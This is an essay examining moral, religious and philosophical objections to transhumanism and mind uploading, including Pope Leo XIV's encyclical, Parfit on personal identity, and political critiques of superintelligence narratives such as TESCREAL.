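Transhumanism could resemble a religion and still be right, so its critics also have to argue against its aims. Some deny that people should want to overcome ageing, death and the body. Others doubt that people could do so, particularly by uploading themselves into computers. Neither objection depends on when superintelligence arrives.

Objections to overcoming human limits apply to some technologies more than others. *The Desire to Upload*, a theological dissertation (Villegas, 2023), distinguishes three routes to a much longer life, which are reducing the effects of ageing, replacing parts of the body with machines, and reproducing the mind in a computer. Arguments that life needs death apply to all three, while arguments about whether a copy would be the same person apply mainly to the third. Research on ageing already has rich backers. In 2021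 a cryptocurrency founder raised more than $27 million for a foundation that works on it, and in 2022 the Saudi government set up another.

### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV (2026) makes the most prominent recent version of the moral objection in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching). He calls AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance", but rejects the idea behind some of the technology that human beings are something to surpass. He discusses transhumanism and posthumanism as "underlying narratives", and likens them to an archipelago because the people who hold them believe many different things.

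Leo fears that if people see ordinary human life as a poor version of something better, the lives furthest from the improved version will begin to look less worthy. People may then justify "necessary sacrifices" in the name of progress and make the most vulnerable bear them. He also thinks that limits are valuable in themselves, because care and love grow within them. People who never fell ill, grew old or needed help would have far fewer occasions to look after one another.

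Leo writes that Christians have always believed in self-transcendence, which they reach through "their fulfillment in love" and with God's help, without contempt for their limitations. He calls this the authentic "more than human". Kurzweil has said something similar in defence of his own views, quoted in Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 11*: "To transcend limitations is precisely what being human is all about." Both believe people are meant to exceed themselves, though they disagree about which limits prevent them from doing so.

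The claim that wanting to surpass the human condition leads people to rank human lives is a prediction about how they will come to think. The ranking does not follow logically, since a doctor can want to cure blindness without thinking less of blind people. Huxley's long support for eugenics is some evidence for the prediction. Nick Bostrom answered an earlier form of this worry in 2005 by arguing that dignity is not scarce, and that a society could respect both enhanced and unenhanced people. His argument shows that people could avoid ranking lives, but it does not show that they would.

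Some of the posthumanists Pope Leo XIV criticises say he has confused them with transhumanists. In universities, "posthumanism" often means a school of thought that questions whether humans stand above other living things, and its members need not want to enhance anyone. The *Open Request for Dialogue with Pope Leo XIV on Posthumanism* replies that posthumanist thinkers have consistently held that no human being is "more human" than another, and that dignity does not depend on ability, productivity or enhancement. On that point they agree with Leo against the transhumanists he has in mind.

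### Secular, Jewish and Protestant versions

Leo bases human dignity on the belief that God created people in his own image. In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt argues that people who don't share this belief also have reason to agree with Leo about human dignity. He borrows an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond. If the only thing wrong with eating people were the killing, people would not object to eating those who had already died, but they do. People also give one another names instead of numbers, and treat a corpse with solemnity even though its intelligence has gone. Harcourt argues that human beings are special to one another in these habits of response, which come before any theology or ethical theory.

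This objection is a good answer to anyone who measures people by their intelligence, and so would have to rank a person with dementia below a capable machine. It is a weaker objection to living longer, because a family would presumably still name and mourn members who lived to 150.

Other secular critics argue that life needs an end. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play, who has been 42 for three hundred years and is bored to the point of despair. Williams thought that anyone who lived forever would either keep the same character and eventually exhaust everything that could interest her, or change enough to stay interested but have little reason to regard the later life as her own. Samuel Scheffler went further and doubted that an immortal life would be a human life. According to a summary by IEET, a think tank sympathetic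 to transhumanism, he argues that value in human life depends on time being scarce, and that people could hardly make sense of their existence without the threat of death.

Both arguments assume too much about what endless life would be like. A person who forgets most of what she did three centuries ago could enjoy much of it again. She would also still have to make choices however long she lived, because some things would stay scarce. A child is only young once, and nobody can be in two places on the same evening. Few researchers on ageing promise a life that cannot end. Villegas reports that Aubrey de Grey, one of the best known, says that repairing the damage of ageing would not prevent death altogether, and that the sociologist James Hughes considers "immortality" mostly an exaggerated name for a lifespan with no fixed limit. Williams's argument is strongest against Kurzweil, who uses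 "immortality" more literally.

Leon Kass, a physician and ethicist who later chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, makes a related case from within Judaism. His First Things essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, named after the Jewish toast "to life," recalls a March 2000 meeting of scientists and theologians on whether to treat death as a disease to be conquered. The main Jewish speaker, a professor at a leading rabbinical seminary, embraced the project without reservation, saying that for Jews God is Life. Kass disagrees, arguing that knowing they will die makes people serious about what they do, and that only mortals can show the courage of risking their lives for something.

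Protestant critics have more to say about the body. In the Patheos interview *Religious Transhumanism 15. Lutheran?* (2023), Noreen Herzfeld, who grew up Lutheran, became a Quaker and teaches computer science and theology in Minnesota, sees uploading minds to computers as a revival of Gnosticism, an ancient family of beliefs in which the spirit must escape the material world. In Christian teaching, God took a human body with all its weaknesses, and worshippers meet him through water, bread and wine. Geraci found purified bodies in both Christian texts and books on robots, but Herzfeld stresses that the risen Jesus still eats, drinks and has his wounds. She contrasts Jesus, who "did not cheat death. He died," with uploading, which would let one part of a person avoid death.

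Herzfeld also objects on grounds that require no faith. She hopes for a reasonably long life, but finds something "massively narcissistic" in wanting an endless one, and asks what resources she would be using that could better serve future generations. The theologian Miroslav Volf, in an essay for Christianity Today (2025), argues that just as it is good to be an eagle or a dolphin, there is goodness in "being human and no more". He and Herzfeld both think God's becoming human confirms this, but a reader with no view about God can still accept the comparison with other animals.

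### The case for posthuman life

Bostrom gave the fullest philosophical reply in a 2008 essay. He defined a posthuman as someone with at least one general capacity (healthy lifespan, intellect or emotion) far beyond what any present-day human can reach without new technology. People already value these capacities. They try to stay healthy, are glad to understand more, and regard losing their memory or their capacity for joy as a misfortune. Bostrom saw no reason why these goods should stop being good beyond the highest level humans have reached. He claimed only that some posthuman lives would be very good, which is consistent with others being dreadful.

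Many people feel that the case for overcoming human limits must be wrong but can't say why. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suggest that this feeling may be status quo bias, a preference for the way things are simply because they are that way. Their test applies to anything that can be increased or decreased. Someone who thinks that both more and less of it would be bad is claiming that the present amount is about the best possible, and needs to explain why.

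LessWrong's *Reversal test* applies the test to lifespan. Suppose an objector says that raising the average human life from 80 years to 160 would do more harm than good. Hardly anyone thinks cutting it to 40 would do good either, so the objector must hold that the current length, which owes much to natural selection, sanitation and medicine, happens to be close to ideal. Bostrom and Ord call this implausible on its face because, when a quantity can vary widely, very few of its possible values are local optima, where a small change in either direction makes things worse.

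They allow several ways of meeting the challenge. One is to argue that evolution has already set a trait at the right level. This works poorly for lifespan, because natural selection does little about defects that appear only after people have had their children. A stronger argument points to the difficulties and risks of the change. Pensions and careers would need rebuilding, and dictators might rule for a century. These are reasons to lengthen lives slowly and watch what happens, and they would be much weaker once the change was complete.

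Bostrom and Ord add a second test for objectors who are still unpersuaded. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe treatment would raise it by the same amount. Nearly everyone would accept the treatment. Years later the poison disappears, so people will become cleverer than they ever were unless they prevent it. Putting the poison back seems absurd. The same reasoning applies to pollution that shortens lives by twenty years and a drug that adds twenty. If nobody would bring the pollution back, people were not objecting to a life of 100 years.

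The reversal test works against someone who says that 80 years is enough. But it compares small steps, so a person can consistently welcome 90 years and have doubts about 1,000. It does not refute Williams or Scheffler, who object to an endless life rather than an extra decade. Volf could also reject the test's terms by drawing on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that people have a reason to keep something valuable even when they could replace it with something slightly better, much as parents would not exchange their child for a more gifted one. Someone who values humanity in this way favours what already exists, but can give a reason for it. The test also does not address Leo's fear about the vulnerable, which does not concern how much of something people have.

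Kurzweil explains the belief that death gives meaning to life as a "deathist meme". Villegas explains that transhumanists use "deathism" to describe any culture that normalises or excuses death, and especially religions that promise an afterlife, because believers who expect to live again have less incentive to fight ageing. There is probably some truth in this, since people do make the best of what they cannot change. But the origin of a belief does not show whether it is true, and the same kind of explanation applies equally well to Kurzweil's own view. Some psychologists hold that fear of death draws people to any story in which they survive it.

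### Believers who want to defeat death

The charge of deathism doesn't fit every believer. Late in 2025, Pope Leo told a crowd in St Peter's Square that death is part of life because it is the passage to eternal life, and that people can call it their sister, as Saint Francis did. The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2026) answers him from the Bible in *Pope Leo Flatters Sister Death*. Jesus told his disciples to raise the dead, and Paul wrote that not everyone would die before being changed, and Cannon reads both passages as instructions. He argues that faith without works is dead and that technology extends human works, so people who believe in resurrection should be trying to bring it about. He prefers the Book of Mormon's description of death as an "awful monster" to the image of death as a sister.

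Leo asked whether science could guarantee that a life without death would be happy. Cannon agrees that it could not, and says people would also need the virtues of Jesus. But he sees no clear point at which medicine becomes transhumanism, since people have used technology to prolong their lives for thousands of years. This argument is awkward for Leo because the Catholic Church runs many hospitals. Leo's best answer is probably that nurses can treat illness without regarding being human as an illness.

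Cannon also expects immortality to be "as tangible and embodied as flesh and bone". On that point he is closer to Herzfeld than to Moravec, although Herzfeld opposes transhumanism and Cannon leads a branch of it. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011), he says that belief in the singularity is not essential to transhumanism and rejects blind faith that the singularity will turn out well.

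*On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist response to Leo's encyclical, welcomes his warning about the vulnerable and accepts that people become more than human through faith, hope and love. But it objects that his Christian humanism dates from the Renaissance and may lack the intellectual tools for a digital age. A reader asked in the comments why Christian transhumanists don't simply speak of becoming "more fully human". If they did, they would disagree with Leo about little except which technologies to use.

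### Would an upload be the same person?

The most ambitious version of the transformation claim is that people can live on in computers. It rests on patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information, which could survive in another material. Patternists argue that a body replaces most of its atoms over the years without the person dying, so a person can't be those particular atoms. What persists is roughly their arrangement, and something else could have the same arrangement. Moravec accepted the consequence in *Mind Children*: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved." He called the rest "mere jelly".

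According to patternism, as Proudfoot (2016) states it in *Heavenly Computation*, a living person, A, and a later upload, B, are the same person if and only if B has the same pattern as A's brain. Suppose that A dies and technicians start two uploads, B and C, from a single scan. Each has A's pattern, so patternism implies that B = A and that C = A. Identity is transitive, meaning that two things identical to a third are identical to each other, so patternism also implies that B = C. But B and C are plainly two people, because they are in different places and having different experiences. B may be learning the piano while C sleeps.

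Herzfeld raises the same difficulty less formally. She asks whether she should copy her brain when she is young and thinks she knows everything or when she is old and has more memories, and, if she does both, "which one is me?"

A patternist could add a rule that the upload is the original person only if there is just one upload. Few futurists would want this rule, because they rely on backup copies to protect people against hardware and software faults. It would also, strangely, make A's survival as B depend on whether somebody in another building had started C, even though nothing about B would be any different.

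One could also treat a person as something like a novel, which exists wherever a copy of it does. B and C would then be two copies of A, just as two paperbacks can both be *Middlemarch*. This view is consistent but offers little comfort, because someone who is dying usually cares about the particular copy that will be lost, even if others survive. Proudfoot herself has suggested that patternists might do better with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. A could then be partly the same person as each upload, and B and C would not have to be fully the same person as each other.

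The philosopher Eric Steinhart, whose book *Digital Afterlives* Proudfoot was reviewing, avoids the contradiction by denying that anything persists by staying the same thing. On his account, a person's future self is a counterpart, a later being related to the present one in the right way, and "I will live again" is true if a computer reanimates a digital counterpart of me. Proudfoot asks why facts about that later being should make a statement about *me* true if I am not identical to it, adapting an objection Saul Kripke made to a similar theory. Steinhart replies that people should stop wanting to remain the same, because only a changed being can have a better life. Proudfoot answers that this assumes the better life would be mine, which is what Steinhart needs to prove.

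The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the reply that most helps the case for uploading, though he did not write to defend it. He imagined surgeons dividing a person's brain and putting each half into a new body, and supposed that either half alone would be enough for the person to survive. If both operations succeed, there are two people afterwards, and by the argument about B and C neither can be the original. But it would be odd to call this as bad as death, since each operation would have counted as a success if the other had failed. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is continuity of memory, character and intention, rather than identity, and two future people can both have that continuity with the original. When he imagined dying shortly after a machine had made a replica of him, he judged that "this way of dying is about as good as ordinary survival".

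If Parfit is right, the two-copies case does much less damage to the hope behind uploading. A person could reasonably care about B and C as her successors if they were conscious, which is a separate dispute. But she would have to give up Kurzweil's promise that she will live forever in the computer. On Parfit's view she dies, though her death matters less than she had thought. Many people who find his reasoning hard to fault would still not choose to be uploaded.

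The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen agreed with Proudfoot that the promised resurrection would fail, but thought she had given the wrong reason. He called her method "analytic nitpicking". He argued that personal identity, like most everyday ideas, is vague and changes with the context, so strict rules such as transitivity may not apply to it. His own beliefs and atoms had changed almost completely since childhood, but he considered himself the same man because there had continuously been a body and personality of roughly the same outline, distinct from the rest of the world. An upload that a superintelligence assembles decades after a person's death lacks this continuity, as well as the person's body and surroundings, which he thought a mind needs.

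Heylighen's reply explains better than Proudfoot's logic why even a single copy might not be enough. It also leaves transhumanists an option that Proudfoot does not mention. Heylighen accepted that someone might keep her identity if electronic parts gradually replaced her body and she could still sense and act on the world. Kurzweil expects something like this, with people uploading themselves so slowly that they never quite notice the transfer. But gradual replacement could still produce a second copy. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes asked what would happen if somebody collected a ship's old planks as sailors replaced them, and built another ship from them. Similarly, if doctors kept every neuron they removed and reassembled the brain, there would again be two candidates for one person. The patient whose brain was gradually replaced has the better claim to continuity, but a patient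 who woke up in the reassembled brain would surely claim to be the same person too.

These arguments concern who an upload would be, and they do not show that uploads are impossible to build. Robin Hanson's society of uploads could exist, work and transform the economy even if none of its members was the person whose brain was scanned. Villegas distinguishes "strong" digital immortality, in which a conscious and changing person lives on, from a "weak" kind, a chatbot with prepared responses. Engineers can already make the weak kind, which may comfort the bereaved but does not benefit the person who died.

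### Thinking without a body

Other scholars have also written about Heylighen's point about bodies. In *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition* (2019), the theologian Victoria Lorrimar draws on embodied cognition, the study of how thought depends on parts of the body beyond the brain. Some of her evidence is metaphors. People speak of a warm welcome because physical affection is warm, and of prices going up because they have watched water rise as they filled a glass. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who collected many such examples, argue that people build abstract ideas out of physical ones. If they are right, the body, which Moravec called "jelly", plays a part in thinking.

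Herzfeld also cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who found that people need emotion to make decisions, including many that they consider purely rational. Emotion begins in the body. A hiker's heart races at a rustling in the undergrowth before she has time to think about what is there.

Kurzweil, who defends uploading, acknowledges that a mind in a new medium "will need a body" because so much of human thinking is directed towards physical needs and desires. He imagines an improved virtual body. Bostrom, another defender, proposes simulated bodies that would give uploads the same sensations as before. An upload would also remember having had a body, and Lorrimar compares uploads to people who lose their hearing late in life but keep the speech patterns they learned earlier. She expects more trouble as uploads develop ideas suited to their new circumstances, which might make it hard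 for them to communicate with people who still have bodies.

Part of Lorrimar's evidence is out of date. In 2019 she could cite AI's poor understanding of stories as a sign that comprehension needs a body. Language models now discuss novels in detail and use bodily metaphors correctly. She had partly allowed for this by noting that machines learn from what people with bodies have written, so their knowledge of bodies is second-hand. But the models' performance shows that a system can do a great deal of abstract work without a body of its own. The argument from embodiment therefore gives more support to the claim that an upload would think differently from the person it came from than to the claim that it could not think.

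Lorrimar does not conclude that Christians must reject uploading. The imperishable body that Paul promised would also differ radically from the present one, and she would rather theologians study how such changes might affect worship than declare them impossible.

### Accepting the forecast and rejecting the goal

Critics of uploading often doubt that it will happen, but other opponents of the value claim have no such doubts about superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, as well as Steve Bannon, once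 Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The signatories' concerns include human extinction and the loss of freedom, dignity and control.

These signatories see the nearness of superintelligence as a reason to oppose the project. Someone who thought it was three hundred years away would have little reason to ask for a ban now. Showing the signatories that it is near would therefore make them more anxious to stop the work, without persuading them that superintelligence would be good.

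Their rejection is conditional, however. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. If researchers could meet the two conditions, he and Leo might disagree, because proof that a machine is safe would not satisfy someone who objects to treating people as something to surpass. It is also hard to see how scientists could meet the first condition, agreement that a superintelligence is safe, without building something close to one.

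On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He thought many of the ethical principles were already known, but that people lacked the institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

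*Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

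Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports Amodei's reply. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction is sensible, because a passenger who lets the car steer has still chosen where to go. It is less clear when a system decides which patients to treat first or which prisoners to release. Each of these decisions is a task, but a government that delegated enough of them would have delegated much of the work of governing.

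Handing decisions to a superintelligence would not change anybody's body, but the case for it has the same form as the case for enhancement. The argument is that human judgement is slow, partial and often wrong, and that a superintelligence could overcome those limits by deciding instead. People who resist this need not be showing status quo bias. Many of them would like machines to make fewer decisions than they do now, so they pass Bostrom and Ord's test for that bias.

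People can object to overcoming human limits without thinking that superintelligence is far away. Altman believes that the singularity is already under way and Wang expects superintelligence soon, yet both want people to stay in charge.

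## Whose interests the singularity story serves

Altman heads OpenAI and Wang runs AI at Meta, so their statements that people should stay in charge raise the question of which people. Political critics of the singularity think that talk of superintelligence has already helped to settle this question in favour of the companies. They argue that the story makes advanced AI seem inevitable, gives its builders authority over what happens next, and draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Some add that it continues an old habit of ranking human beings by their worth. Evidence for one of these claims is seldom evidence for another.

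### Inevitability

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, observes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that since the mid-twentieth century forecasters have kept placing human-level AI a couple of decades away. He thinks this timing is convenient because it is close enough to justify enormous investment now but too distant for anybody to have to answer for the forecast. Executives talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people in most kinds of thinking, as if its arrival were beyond anyone's control. When they say that no one can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us."

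His better argument is that investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers go where the funding is, and other approaches to AI run short of both money and researchers. The forecast may then come true because people acted on it. It could still be a reasonable forecast, since rich companies often succeed at what they spend most on. But the outcome would not have been inevitable, because different investors or laws could have produced something else.

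Part of this account is out of date. Musk, Altman and Clark now say that the singularity has begun, so they are not placing it comfortably far in the future. Not everyone who thinks superintelligence is near believes it is inevitable. Vinge thought it was, but the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence are calling for a prohibition.

The American public does not seem resigned either, even if executives hoped that talk of inevitability would make people give up. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short moratoria that might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity.

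Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) describes a related way of avoiding politics. According to a review by the political scientist Henry Farrell, *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (2026), Becker thinks the promise of limitless energy, time and resources lets people wish away their hardest problems. Someone who expects AI to fix the climate need not argue about who should burn less fuel. Becker holds that people see the range of their political choices only once they accept that physical limits are real.

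Farrell compares the believers to the alchemists who persuaded the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II to squander his realm's money on the Philosopher's Stone. The comparison fits some of what they promise, such as raising the dead and putting whole galaxies to human use. It fits AI research much less well, because no alchemist ever made gold, whereas scientists do use machine learning to simulate how proteins fold. Farrell mentions this, and says that Becker writes about AI as an idea and says little about the working technology. But the claim that superintelligence is near is now based largely on what that technology does.

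### The builders as guardians

If superintelligence is inevitable, it matters a great deal who builds it first. O'Sullivan thinks this is how AI executives have become humanity's "reluctant guardians". They warn that the technology could be catastrophic, add that somebody less careful will build it if they don't, and conclude that the safest course is to go faster. Governments have taken the forecasts seriously. Farrell says the Biden administration bet national security on AGI arriving soon, and that the Trump administration and its allies in the Gulf seem to expect AI to put them in charge of the world.

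O'Sullivan's main example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them all. Altman returned, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that profit, not saving humanity, decided the matter. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help his claim that the story of superintelligence gives the builders their power, because the directors had a formal duty to humanity and lost to people with money and scarce skills. He partly concedes this when he says companies set the rhetoric aside once it gets in the way of capital.

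Companies can also define AGI in commercial terms. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI that could create $100 billion in profits. AI that ran a very profitable advertising business could meet that definition without resembling Good's ultraintelligent machine.

Some critics go further and treat the warnings as marketing, arguing that saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful enough to be worth buying. They can point to Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

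A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 quotes that line. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to use a California law against unfair competition to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims.

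Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accepts the AI companies' warnings about catastrophe. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", Musk's talk of "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity, then comments, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The plaintiffs also agree with the companies that AI may soon begin a runaway process of improving itself, and they use this agreement to argue that the companies should stop.

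Warnings have also caused the companies trouble from the opposite direction. An antitrust suit in September 2026 accused four of them of coordinating to slow AI down, possibly harming their paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

None of this proves that the executives were sincere, since an advertisement can backfire, but it makes marketing a poor explanation of the warnings as a whole. Good and Vinge worried about control with nothing to sell, and Altman called superhuman machine intelligence perhaps the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded. The complaint's most recent example is Anthropic's filing for a share offering, in which the company tells investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic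 AI incident. A company has legal reasons to disclose such a risk, because shareholders might otherwise sue, but the disclosure is an odd way to attract investors. A warning can be both sincere and profitable, and some of these probably are.

### Attention to present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public weighs risks, quotes their complaint that "fearmongering narratives" about human extinction are not constructive. O'Sullivan thinks such narratives hide, for example, the handheld devices that direct workers around Amazon warehouses and time their movements. He also points to the hundreds of thousands of content moderators, most of them in poorer countries, who look at images of abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter them.

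One version of the objection concerns what individuals worry about, which researchers can test directly. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They assigned participants to read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much each would matter.

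In the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. The second experiment, in May, with 1,500 people from each country, produced the one result that favours the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). If anything, they also thought immediate harms more likely.

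Hoes and Gilardi then ran a third experiment in June, with 4,800 Americans, partly to replicate these results. The drop in perceived impact did not recur, and the estimate was instead a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The existential headlines again made AI seem more capable of existential harm, by 0.25 points on the five-point scale. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

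*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments don't support so broad a claim, because participants answered straight after reading a few headlines and could rate every danger highly. Newspapers and ministries have to choose, since their space and budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

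Warnings about extinction would be a poor way to distract the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work on communication and policy and want the public more involved in governing AI, find that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilised people for long. People avoid thinking about their own deaths and find exponential growth hard to imagine. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

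The evidence about institutions is thinner. O'Sullivan points to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which placed its firmest obligations on the developers of very large models, and to a British taskforce on extreme risks. But Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. O'Sullivan also mentions the European Union's AI Act, but grants that it tries to regulate present harms.

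American politics in October 2026 looked more like a division of labour between federal and state governments. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the federal Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a study of AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. In the same week's news, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

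Campaign spending gives the critics better support. Gage divides AI politics into six factions. The one she calls AI Ethics, which includes critics of bias and surveillance, has influence but spent nothing on the 2026 elections, while groups worried about catastrophe spent tens of millions of dollars. Those groups' donors might not otherwise have funded campaigns against biased software, but legislators who consider campaign money will notice which groups have it.

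### TESCREAL and the ranking of human beings

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a set of older beliefs. They coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the magazine Truthdig, as the publisher recalls in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, and published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. The letters stand for seven movements:

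- transhumanism
- Extropianism, the movement that Max More founded
- singularitarianism, the belief that people will soon create superhuman intelligence
- cosmism, which in its modern form looks forward to new kinds of mind spreading through space
- Rationalism, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky and tries to improve how people reason
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to work out how to do the most good
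- longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics

*The TESCREAL Bundle* asks how AGI became a dominant goal in AI, according to DAIR's page for the paper. It argues that the movements in its acronym, including transhumanism and singularitarianism, supplied both the people who wanted AGI and the reasons for wanting it. These movements share members and a vision of a vast posthuman future, which can make harm to people alive now look small by comparison.

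Gebru and Torres trace the link to eugenics through two waves, a distinction that Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. First-wave eugenicists, from the late nineteenth century, wanted to improve the human stock over generations by controlling who had children. Second-wave eugenicists, who followed advances in genetics in the late twentieth century, hope to improve people directly and usually leave the choice to parents. Julian Huxley was a personal link between the first wave and transhumanism. Globaia, which has published a guide to the paper, notes his role in the British Eugenics Society, of which he became president soon after his 1957 essay appeared. Gebru and Torres argue that the later movements kept the basic idea that some kinds of human being are better than others, in large part because of their intelligence.

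Transhumanism's descent from eugenics proves little by itself. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also did much to found modern statistics, and that does not discredit statistics. There is also a real difference between a state that sterilises people and a couple who choose among embryos. The criticism is stronger where eugenic concerns appear in recent work. Bostrom's 2002 paper on human extinction lists "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intellectually able people might have more children, among the things that could cut short humanity's future. He thought genetic engineering would make the problem irrelevant long before it mattered, but he still treated the distribution of talent in a population as a question of survival, a concern familiar to eugenicists in the 1920s.

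Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on their historical one. They say that an AGI is an "unscoped" system, with no particular intended purpose, so nobody can specify what it should do and test whether it does so safely. This may be the most useful part of the paper, though the discussion of eugenics has somewhat overshadowed it.

Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, argues in a 2019 response to Geraci that fear of AI as an existential risk is closely linked to "White Crisis", an anxiety about losing white dominance as people who are not white increasingly contest it. He sees both as the latest form of an entanglement of race and religion that began before European colonialism and helped to justify it. He argues that apocalyptic talk about AI is a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for keeping white dominance.

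Ali improves on Geraci by asking whose world people are afraid of losing. But his explanation of why people fear superintelligence is hard to test, because he does not say how they would act differently if they were simply worried about a dangerous machine. Narrower claims about race and empire are easier to check. O'Sullivan reports that Musk's AI company emits 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other hazardous pollutants in Boxtown, a largely Black, working-class part of Memphis. Residents can measure these emissions, and they have grounds for complaint whether or not anyone at the company believes in a singularity.

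### One movement or several

In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), the transhumanist sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, argue that the acronym works like a conspiracy theory, merging philosophies with incompatible tenets into one toxic bundle and attributing the result to a Silicon Valley cabal. They think these philosophies have flaws, and they want a left futurism that would correct them. Hughes is something of a counterexample himself, because he has spent decades arguing for human enhancement and against leaving it to the market. The two repeated their case in July 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times*, where they also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

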